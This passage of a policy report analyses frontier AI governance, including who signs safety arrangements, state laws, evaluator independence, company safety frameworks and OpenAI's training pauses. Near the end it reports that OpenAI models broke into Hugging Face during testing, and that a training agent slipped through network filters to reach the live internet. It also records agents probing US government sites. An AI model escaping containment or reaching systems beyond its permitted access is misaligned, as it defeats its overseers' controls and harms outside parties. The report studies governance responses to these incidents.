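The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Its signers promise to work towards common evaluation methods and to share warnings of serious incidents, and the developers among them also promise to support outside testing "where appropriate". The published lists of its signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society organisations. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but names only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and no civil society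 organisations. Later changes may explain part of the difference, since the Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements and still being updated.

The two copies also differ in wording. Only the Dutch one lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. Somebody may have revised the declaration after the first governments and companies signed it. Without a rule on who keeps the official text and list, an outsider can't tell which copy a given company accepted.

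*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussion. An observer of this kind hears what the others intend without making any commitments.

The next table combines these lists for ten developers.

| Developer | Published framework, December 2025 | CAISI agreement, May 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
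|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | No | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column. Of the six companies whose leaders signed Trump's accord, four did not join the Paris Call six weeks later. A promise in one arrangement therefore may not cover every company in the field, even among American companies that have accepted similar promises elsewhere.

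No Chinese developer appears in any of the four columns, although Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments. A company that has joined no arrangement can still build frontier models, though testers may be able to examine them. Axios notes that CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose model weights can be downloaded. Such testing needs no agreement with the developer, but it can begin only after the weights are released.

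### When the law decides who is in

A statute can cover companies that would rather stay out, but it has to define them. American lawmakers mostly do this by the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, and by either the cost of that computation or the developer's revenue. CSIS traces the computation test in the American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and notes that the European Union's threshold is lower.

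California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Only "large" developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework. Smaller developers above the computation threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

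Four invented developers, all offering their models in both places, show how much the choice of test matters.

| Training computation and annual revenue | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $2 billion | Full duties | Presumed systemic risk |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $50 million | Lighter duties | Presumed systemic risk |
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |
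| 5 × 10²⁴ operations, $2 billion | Not covered | Covered only if the Commission designates the model |

The second developer is a difficult case for California's revenue test. Its model took as much computation as the first developer's and may be just as dangerous, but a young company can train such a model before it has much revenue. The test spares firms that could not afford a compliance department, which is a reasonable aim, but a company's revenue does not determine what its model can do.

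Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Its advantage is that a developer knows the figure early, often before training begins, whereas it learns what a model can do only by testing it. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. The Commission's power of designation addresses this, but makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether it is covered.

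According to CSIS, Senate Bill 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. California's earlier Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Computing providers can see that a customer is running a very large training job even if the customer has not joined any voluntary arrangement, so leaving providers out removes a possible check on such developers.

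### What it costs to leave

Ostrom's exit rules determine when the holder of a position may, must or must not leave. The declarations from Seoul and Paris have no such rules, so a company can stop complying without notifying anyone.

Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list could mean that the company withdrew, that it had never quite agreed, or that an official made a mistake. Outsiders would know which if the declaration required signers to give notice before leaving.

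The Seoul commitments have no rule for expelling signers either. The six original signers missing from METR's list still count toward the total of twenty, although each promised a framework by February 2025. Keeping every signer can keep the total up, but readers can then learn little from the membership list about how signers behave.

A company can also withdraw from an arrangement for one model and stay in it for the rest. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give its new Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had usually tested leading models before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said that it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" (Koopman 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). No reported penalty followed. The institute had good reason to be polite, since its access to the next model also depended on the company's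 goodwill.

A company that leaves risks damaging its reputation and making harsher laws more likely. That risk is small unless the company markets itself as careful.

Companies join an arrangement more readily when they know they can leave it easily. American state legislation shows a similar trade-off at the point of entry. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. An arrangement that is easy to leave may therefore attract more signatories than a strict one. But companies have the most reason to leave when a promise to hold back a dangerous model is hardest to keep, which is when the promise is meant to apply.

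Companies that the state laws cover cannot leave just by announcing it. A developer would have to reduce its revenue, train smaller models or withdraw from the state's market, any of which would harm its business far more than a week of bad press.

### The roles that exist

Three roles recur across the arrangements: the developer, the government tester and the private evaluator.

Anyone with enough money, chips and skilled staff can become a developer. None of the arrangements in the table above requires a licence, although OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. A licence is a boundary rule because a company would have to meet a standard before it could become a developer, and a regulator could end its role by revoking the licence. The state laws instead impose duties on companies that are already developers.

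Governments created testers such as CAISI and the UK institute, but these testers can't do much before a release unless developers give them access. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. This is the best evidence that government testers actually carry out their role, though the count doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was or whether developers changed anything as a result.

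Private evaluators have the least secure role. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to use outside evaluators, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to Senate Bill 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, by contrast, makes outside audits compulsory.

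The Paris Call mentions "qualified independent evaluators", which looks like a boundary rule with two conditions. But the text doesn't define either condition or specify who decides whether an evaluator meets them. In practice the developer decides, because it controls access to the model.

### When the developer chooses its evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can influence the findings without asking the evaluator to change them. It can choose a firm known for lenient methods, or one that specialises in risks where the model does well. It can also decline to invite back a firm whose findings embarrassed it. Evaluators can foresee this, so one that depends on repeat access has a reason to state its doubts mildly.

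Letting a developer choose among evaluators can distort the result even if all of them are honest. Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability and that any one evaluator has a 70% chance of finding it. If a public body assigned one evaluator at random, the model would get a clean report 30% of the time. If the developer could instead hire three evaluators and publish whichever report it liked, the chance that all three would find the problem is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the developer would have at least one clean report to publish about 66% of the time. These invented figures assume that the evaluators err independently. Evaluators that share methods would tend to miss the same things, which would bring the 66% down towards 30%. An information rule that required every report to be published would remove the developer's advantage, so it may be a remedy for a weak boundary rule.

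There are decent reasons to let developers choose their own evaluators. An evaluator may need access to unreleased models and the details of their safeguards, which a careless one could leak. Few organisations have the skill to do the work, and a developer is well placed to judge which of them can protect confidential information. American listed companies also choose their own financial auditors, but only from firms registered with a public oversight board that can inspect and bar them. AI evaluation has no equivalent register. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would exclude evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs. This is a useful minimum, though a developer could still choose the most lenient of the remaining firms.

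The White House accord has the same weakness. Each company is to "partner with" an independent external auditor, but Rugaber and colleagues report no conditions on who may serve and no government role in the choice.

### The American tester and its independence

A government tester avoids some of these problems because developers do not fund it or appoint its staff. But it answers to the government, and the history of CAISI shows how much a tester's position can change while its work continues under the same agreements.

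The centre signed its first two agreements under President Biden, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing, although Axios writes that observers had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI development. But the change of government was enough to reopen the terms of its first two agreements with developers. When the three new agreements came in May 2026, the Commerce Department disclosed that it had renegotiated the earlier two to reflect the Commerce secretary's directions and the president's AI Action Plan.

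The US centre's leadership also changed repeatedly during the same months. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April and was reportedly pushed out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. By November the head of the parent institute was also serving as acting director, and the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke carried by ABC News, reports these changes and puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

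Whom the staff answer to became a public question in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

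The Associated Press story of 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials told Burke that people at the centre "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources and differ on how formal the arrangement is, but they agree on the direction of reporting. CAISSI is still formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but if the accounts are right, the rule-in-use is that its officials answer to people close to the president.

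Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which it plainly needs. The centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, which lends the critics some support, and in August Congress began to ask why. By then, if The Information is right, the two White House officials had been invited to help run it for several months. Political interference could explain the halt in publishing, but so could the small office's loss of its director and many of its staff.

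Independence from developers and independence from politicians need separate boundary rules. A ban on financial ties with AI companies would make the body independent of developers. Protecting it from politicians would need something like a fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for stated causes, as some American regulators have. The published accounts give no sign that CAISSI's directors had such protection, and Burns's tenure of only four days suggests that they did not.

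### Testing for America first

In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that Politico reported the request on 24 September and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior official said the request was made because the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and also "because they're American companies".

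The request acted as a boundary rule on the position of British tester. The UK institute had entered that position through voluntary arrangements with the companies, but its entry for each new model now depended on a third party outside those arrangements. The international network that both countries belong to did not remove this dependence, because it deals with testing methods and gives members no right to access one another's models.

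It is less clear whether the request changed what companies did. Koopman writes that Anthropic "appears to have already followed the request" by withholding Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's explanation was that the model was at first available only to American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The UK institute did receive OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both cases could fit a single policy, since the Americans may have tested Astra first and left the British enough time, but the companies may also have made their own choices.

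The word "request" may understate the pressure. According to CSIS, the government had used an export control directive on 12 June to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A company that has received one binding order has good reason to treat the next request as more than a request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report came within about three weeks of the first news of the restriction. Neither the restriction nor its reversal involved a published rule, so no published rule would prevent another change. A written agreement between the two governments on the order of testing, with a limit on how long the first tester may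 take, would give the British institute a firmer basis for early access than the companies' goodwill.

### The roles that are missing or thin

An independent monitor would check whether companies keep their promises, which is a different job from testing a model. The Seoul commitments create no such position. In September, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" of the White House accord, and he promised to name someone to oversee it. ABC News reported in early November that the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The accord does require internal committees, but they sit within each company's board, so their members depend on the company for their seats.

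Employees who report wrongdoing do some of a monitor's work. In the Paris Call, governments promise them confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. Whistleblower protections are also common in the rules that CSIS compared, though the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act lack them. But nobody appoints whistleblowers, so an arrangement that relies on them gets no reports until an employee is alarmed enough to take the risk.

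None of these arrangements has a published position of arbiter, a person or panel that could settle a dispute between a developer and an evaluator. This affects decisions about who can take part as well as decisions about release. If a developer rejects an evaluator as unqualified, the evaluator has no one to appeal to.

The public has almost no place of its own. Governments represent their citizens in the Paris Call, and the Canadian list includes four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. These four signed the declaration, but its three main commitments assign tasks to policymakers, researchers and developers, so a campaigning body has a task only if it counts as one of these. It is also hard to say who could speak for the public. Civil society groups appoint themselves, and the four on the list work mainly on AI or international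 affairs, so they may not share the priorities of people who worry about their jobs or electricity bills. A parliament has a better claim to represent the public, but Congress learned only afterwards that CAISSI had stopped publishing, and had to ask why.

The Paris Call also gives no position, and therefore no duties, to people who alter models after release. Its developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can attempt it. They don't have to apply for this role, and the original developer can't remove them from it.

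## What developers must do and which harms count: choice and scope rules

Once a developer joins an arrangement, choice rules determine what it must do and scope rules determine which harms it must prevent. Companies' safety frameworks contain most rules of both types. Each company drafts its own framework, so one framework may require a step that another only describes as good practice.

### One model, four steps

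Suppose a company has trained a model that can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Under a typical framework, the company defines a capability threshold, tests whether the model has reached it, adds safeguards if it has, and then releases the model or holds it back.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets it at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's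 threshold, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes from version 3.0 of its framework, depends on whether the help would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

The table gives the operative words at each step. The readings in the last column are this report's own.

| Step | Company | Operative words | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Anthropic | "would call for heightened mitigations" | Describes |
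| Threshold | OpenAI | "are required to have robust and effective safeguards" | Obliges |
| Threshold | Google DeepMind | "may pose heightened risk" | Describes |
| Test | Anthropic | "will put significant effort into investigating" | Obliges the company to try |
| Test | OpenAI | "are designed to detect" | Describes |
| Safeguard | Anthropic, for itself | "will maintain or improve" | Obliges |
| Safeguard | Anthropic, for the whole industry | "should make a strong argument" | Recommends |
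| Safeguard | OpenAI, during development at Critical | "require safeguards" | Obliges |
| Release | OpenAI, at High | "do not deploy" | Obliges |
| Release | Anthropic | "will delay" | Obliges, but only in two situations |

OpenAI's "do not deploy" works as a "must not", although it reads like a description of the company's habits, because a release that contradicted it would be a breach. The ban ends once OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

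The word "may" can also mean different things. In Google DeepMind's sentence it expresses only a possibility. In xAI's framework, which describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", it gives the company permission to use them but does not require it to.

METR lists Google DeepMind's framework among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development, so it does contain duties at the last step. Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not development, Magic and Nvidia have the reverse, and Cohere has neither. Meta's wording is among the firmest. If a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, it says "we will stop development".

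Anthropic's policy would require the company to maintain its existing protections for the weapons model, whatever other companies do. These include software that screens for dangerous requests, checks on trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Anthropic also recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will. If the protections were in place but the argument was weak, the policy would not by itself require Anthropic to hold the model back. The company would have to explain in its next periodic risk report whether it thought the benefits justified the risks, and why.

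### Actions and outcomes

A rule on actions might require a developer to screen every request for signs of weapons work, but the developer can comply by running screening software that works badly. A rule on outcomes, such as a ban on letting any user obtain a working recipe for a nerve agent, avoids this problem. It also uses the developer's better knowledge of its own model and stays relevant when someone invents a better technique.

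Ostrom thought outcome rules need measurable outcomes. A regulator can order a power station to fit a filter, or it can cap the sulphur that leaves the chimney. The cap works only if somebody can measure the sulphur and trace it to a chimney. Without a measurement, nobody can establish a breach, and the operator cannot tell how much to change.

Catastrophes are hard to use as a measure because they are rare. A hypothetical model with a 1% chance each year of contributing to one has a 95% chance of going five years without doing so, and a model a hundred times safer has a 99.95% chance. After five years without a catastrophe, a regulator could hardly tell the two apart. It is also a bad idea to enforce a rule only after the harm has happened when that harm could be a pandemic.

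Developers therefore measure what a model can do and treat that as a stand-in for the harm it might cause. Even capabilities can be hard to measure. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, effective computing power that would normally grow 9-fold in a year grows 81-fold, which is two years' growth in one. But the company has to compare the actual pace with the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly once researchers use AI every day. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

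Anthropic has also moved its safeguards closer to outcome rules. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls required at each capability level. The company found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk. Developers can then adopt better controls as they appear, but a checker has to judge the quality of an argument instead of comparing controls against a list. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment.

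OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a scope closer to a countable outcome. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it defines systemic risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Investigators can measure this harm after an incident, but before a release OpenAI still has to forecast whether its model could foreseeably cause it.

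### What older industries do differently

Makers of medical devices, cars and aircraft have dealt with the same difficulty for decades. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative and several partner organisations, compares their approach with that of AI companies. It sets the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta beside international risk management standards, chiefly ISO 31000 and its adaptation for AI, ISO/IEC 23894. Under these standards, an organisation first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, compares the estimates with the criteria, and treats the risks that are too high.

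In the comparison, AI frameworks often skipped the middle of this sequence. They define a capability threshold and attach safeguards to it, but don't state why the threshold is set at that level or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. If a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, the company can tell whether the score exceeds its threshold, but not whether it means one extra attack in ten years or in ten thousand. A company's "high" thresholds for biology and hacking may therefore represent very different amounts of risk.

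Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies link each threshold to a level of risk, justify it, and specify in advance what an evaluation can lead to, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards, stopping development or withholding release. In IAD terms, this would add choice rules where many frameworks depend on judgement. They also make recommendations about the risk that remains after safeguards are in place and how a company weighs it against the expected benefits.

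The frameworks have strengths that the standards lack. They name particular dangers, set triggers for testing and sometimes provide for outside assessment, whereas the standards are often abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three. The Oxford study used 2025 texts, and Anthropic's later risk reports go some way towards the study's recommendations, since they must assess the risk left after safeguards and explain how the company weighs risks and benefits.

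### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a simpler halting rule that did not depend on what competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors' conduct and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

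| What Anthropic knows about rivals | What it must do with a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes its lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
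| At least one of these rivals cannot make a strong safety argument | No duty to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Use its best judgement |

The policy sets out the situations in the first two rows, and the last two rows follow from their wording. One careless rival is enough to remove the duty in the second row. If each of five rivals had an independent 90% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 59% chance that all five could. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and rivals do not usually show one another their unreleased safeguards.

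The clause on rival developers in OpenAI's framework works differently. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

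Both clauses turn an obligation into a conditional permission. OpenAI's clause adds an exception to the rule "we must not deploy this model without these safeguards", namely "unless a rival has done so, in which case we may deploy with weaker ones". Anthropic's clause has a similar effect, but it limits when the duty begins. The company must delay only when the evidence about rivals is favourable. Otherwise the default condition for choice rules applies and it may go ahead. Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it would "remain free" to pause in any circumstances, though a company has that freedom even without a policy.

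Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument has force when several companies are creating the same danger, because a pause by one would not remove it. It is weaker for harms that one company's model could cause by itself, such as a runaway agent harming a hospital, because other companies' poor safeguards do not reduce that risk.

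The clauses can also reinforce one another. Suppose two developers each promise to hold back if the other does. Both must wait if each believes the other will, but if each believes the other is about to release, both may release without breaking their promises. A third developer with no framework can unintentionally lead both to release. Each release with weak safeguards also raises the existing level of risk, so the next one adds proportionately less and is easier to excuse. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

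A shared threshold would deal with the problem more directly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, describes a proposal for all leading developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed limits. Each developer would then know what its rivals had to do. The proposal does not set the first limit or define what counts as passing the check, so it does not yet create a choice rule.

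### Which harms count

Frontier safety frameworks cover a short list of extreme harms. The table shows which of these harms have a capability threshold or tracked category in the versions of three companies' main frameworks described above.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes |
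| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI that escapes control or sabotages its developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |

A company marked "no" for a harm may still address it in other ways. Anthropic's risk reports may cover more dangers than its thresholds do, and a separate usage policy covers many kinds of misuse. OpenAI's governance framework (2026) covers manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. But without a threshold for a harm, a framework sets no fixed point at which the company must do more. Cyberattacks are the most striking gap in Anthropic's column, because hacking ability led OpenAI to restrict work on its Astra model in August 2026.

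The scope of OpenAI's rules is harder to establish because the company has two documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" from the governance framework and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. Anthropic also addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. An analyst who reads only a company's better-known framework could therefore report a gap that the company has filled elsewhere.

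Most of the harms people already experience from AI, including fraud, lost jobs and unfair decisions about loans or housing, fall outside these frameworks. Cohere and Nvidia are partial exceptions, since both list unlawful discrimination. A narrow scope has advantages, because staff who must check every possible harm before a release may check none of them well. But within a framework, the default condition applies to the harms it omits, so any limit on them has to come from ordinary law or another company policy.

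### Training and internal use

A model can also do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

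OpenAI's framework already had some rules for development. A model at the High level needed "appropriate security controls" while the company was building it, but needed the full safeguards only before deployment. A model at the Critical level needed safeguards during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. A model below Critical could therefore be dangerous inside the company before the strictest rules applied.

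OpenAI then stopped work several times in three months.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet | The Hugging Face breach |
| 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Tests of Astra's hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release; the largest planned run also went on hold | The breach and the Astra tests |
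| September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape onto the live internet |

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, though its tests did not show that it had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI told Axios that its framework required the slowdown (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the framework's duty begins when a model "reaches" Critical, so OpenAI applied a stricter rule than the written one.

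OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The framework allows this because it requires OpenAI to add safeguards at the Critical level but does not ban release. OpenAI again judged for itself whether those safeguards were sufficient.

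The reinforcement learning pause went beyond the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework, which it planned to revise. It also announced a new monitoring rule for training and tests that involve tools, covering every model at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to" pause the activity. Doubt therefore leads to a pause under this rule, whereas it leaves Anthropic free to continue under its commitments about rivals. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers, so OpenAI has a reason to relax the rule if nothing goes wrong for a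 while.

The September pause was instead triggered by a failed assumption. OpenAI had based its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe enough, on the model being unable to reach the live internet. On 20 September an agent in training, which should have had only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more adversarial testing, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents on American government websites. The pause ended on 1 October.

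This halt came after the company learned that its containment was weaker than it had believed. A capability threshold alone would not have produced the halt, since the model's abilities had not changed. A halting rule tied to the assumptions of a safety case can catch such failures if someone has written those assumptions down. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the escape, proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", not a duty.

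By November OpenAI had firmer rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a run stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

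The review before staff use covers a stage that Anthropic's policy regulates more loosely. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves "relevant" decisions about development and deployment. A more specific rule applies when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than those it has already analysed. Anthropic must then publish an analysis within 30 days, by which time staff may have been using the model for weeks.

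OpenAI announced its new stages in a post on its website. The review before staff use will be harder to drop if OpenAI also writes it into its published framework, which Senate Bill 53 makes binding.

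## Who decides, and what happens without agreement: aggregation rules

In September 2026 OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Aggregation rules determine whose judgement counts in such a decision, how several people's judgements combine, and what happens when those people cannot agree.

### One person, a committee or everyone

The simplest aggregation rule lets one person decide. This person, whom Ostrom calls an "expert" or a "dictator", may consult others but does not need their consent. A group can also hand a decision to a committee, which needs its own aggregation rule. Someone with a veto can block a proposal but cannot adopt one alone.

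Other rules give every participant equal weight. Under unanimity, everyone must agree. For example, a safe deposit box opens only with both the customer's key and the clerk's. Majority voting falls between unanimity and the other extreme, where any one person can act for the whole group, as when one caller requests an ambulance.

Requiring more people to agree prevents some bad decisions but also blocks some good ones. Suppose each of two executives has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If both must approve and their errors are independent, a dangerous model gets through only 4% of the time. But if each also has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, a safe one gets through only 64% of the time. If the second executive always follows the first, the second approval adds no protection.

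A rule that several people must agree is incomplete without a lack-of-agreement rule, which settles what happens if they don't. If a committee of four splits two against two, for example, this rule determines whether things stay as they are or change. Ostrom lists four possible fallbacks: the existing situation continues, nobody gets anything, the outcome is chosen at random, or an outside rule or person determines it.

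Even "the existing situation continues" can be an ambiguous fallback for an AI model. Without agreement, a model still inside the company stays there, which favours caution, but a model already on sale stays on sale, which favours the developer's revenue.

### The landing-slot experiments

American airports provide evidence of how much the fallback matters. In 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited hourly takeoffs and landings at O'Hare in Chicago, Kennedy and La Guardia in New York, and Washington National. At each airport, a committee of airlines shared out these slots. *Allocating Airport Slots* (Svorenčík, 2017), a history of the episode, notes that the committees' decisions had to be unanimous. They reached agreement every six months for ten years, although nobody knew exactly what the FAA would do if a committee failed to agree.

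After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, officials at the Civil Aeronautics Board worried that the committees could keep out new competitors. The board commissioned a study from three economists, published as *Alternative Methods of Allocating Airport Slots* (Grether, Isaac and Plott, 1979). The economists set up laboratory committees made up mostly of adults, preferring people with some connection to the aerospace industry. They scaled down estimates of real demand at Washington National and made slots very valuable to some participants and nearly worthless to others.

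The experimenters combined unanimity with three fallbacks. If a committee failed to agree, its members kept the slots they already had, received slots at random, or lost slots to members with few or none, a rule Ostrom compares to Robin Hood. Plott (1986) recalls in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that the experimenters kept the participants' preferences the same and changed only the fallback, and that the outcomes changed with it.

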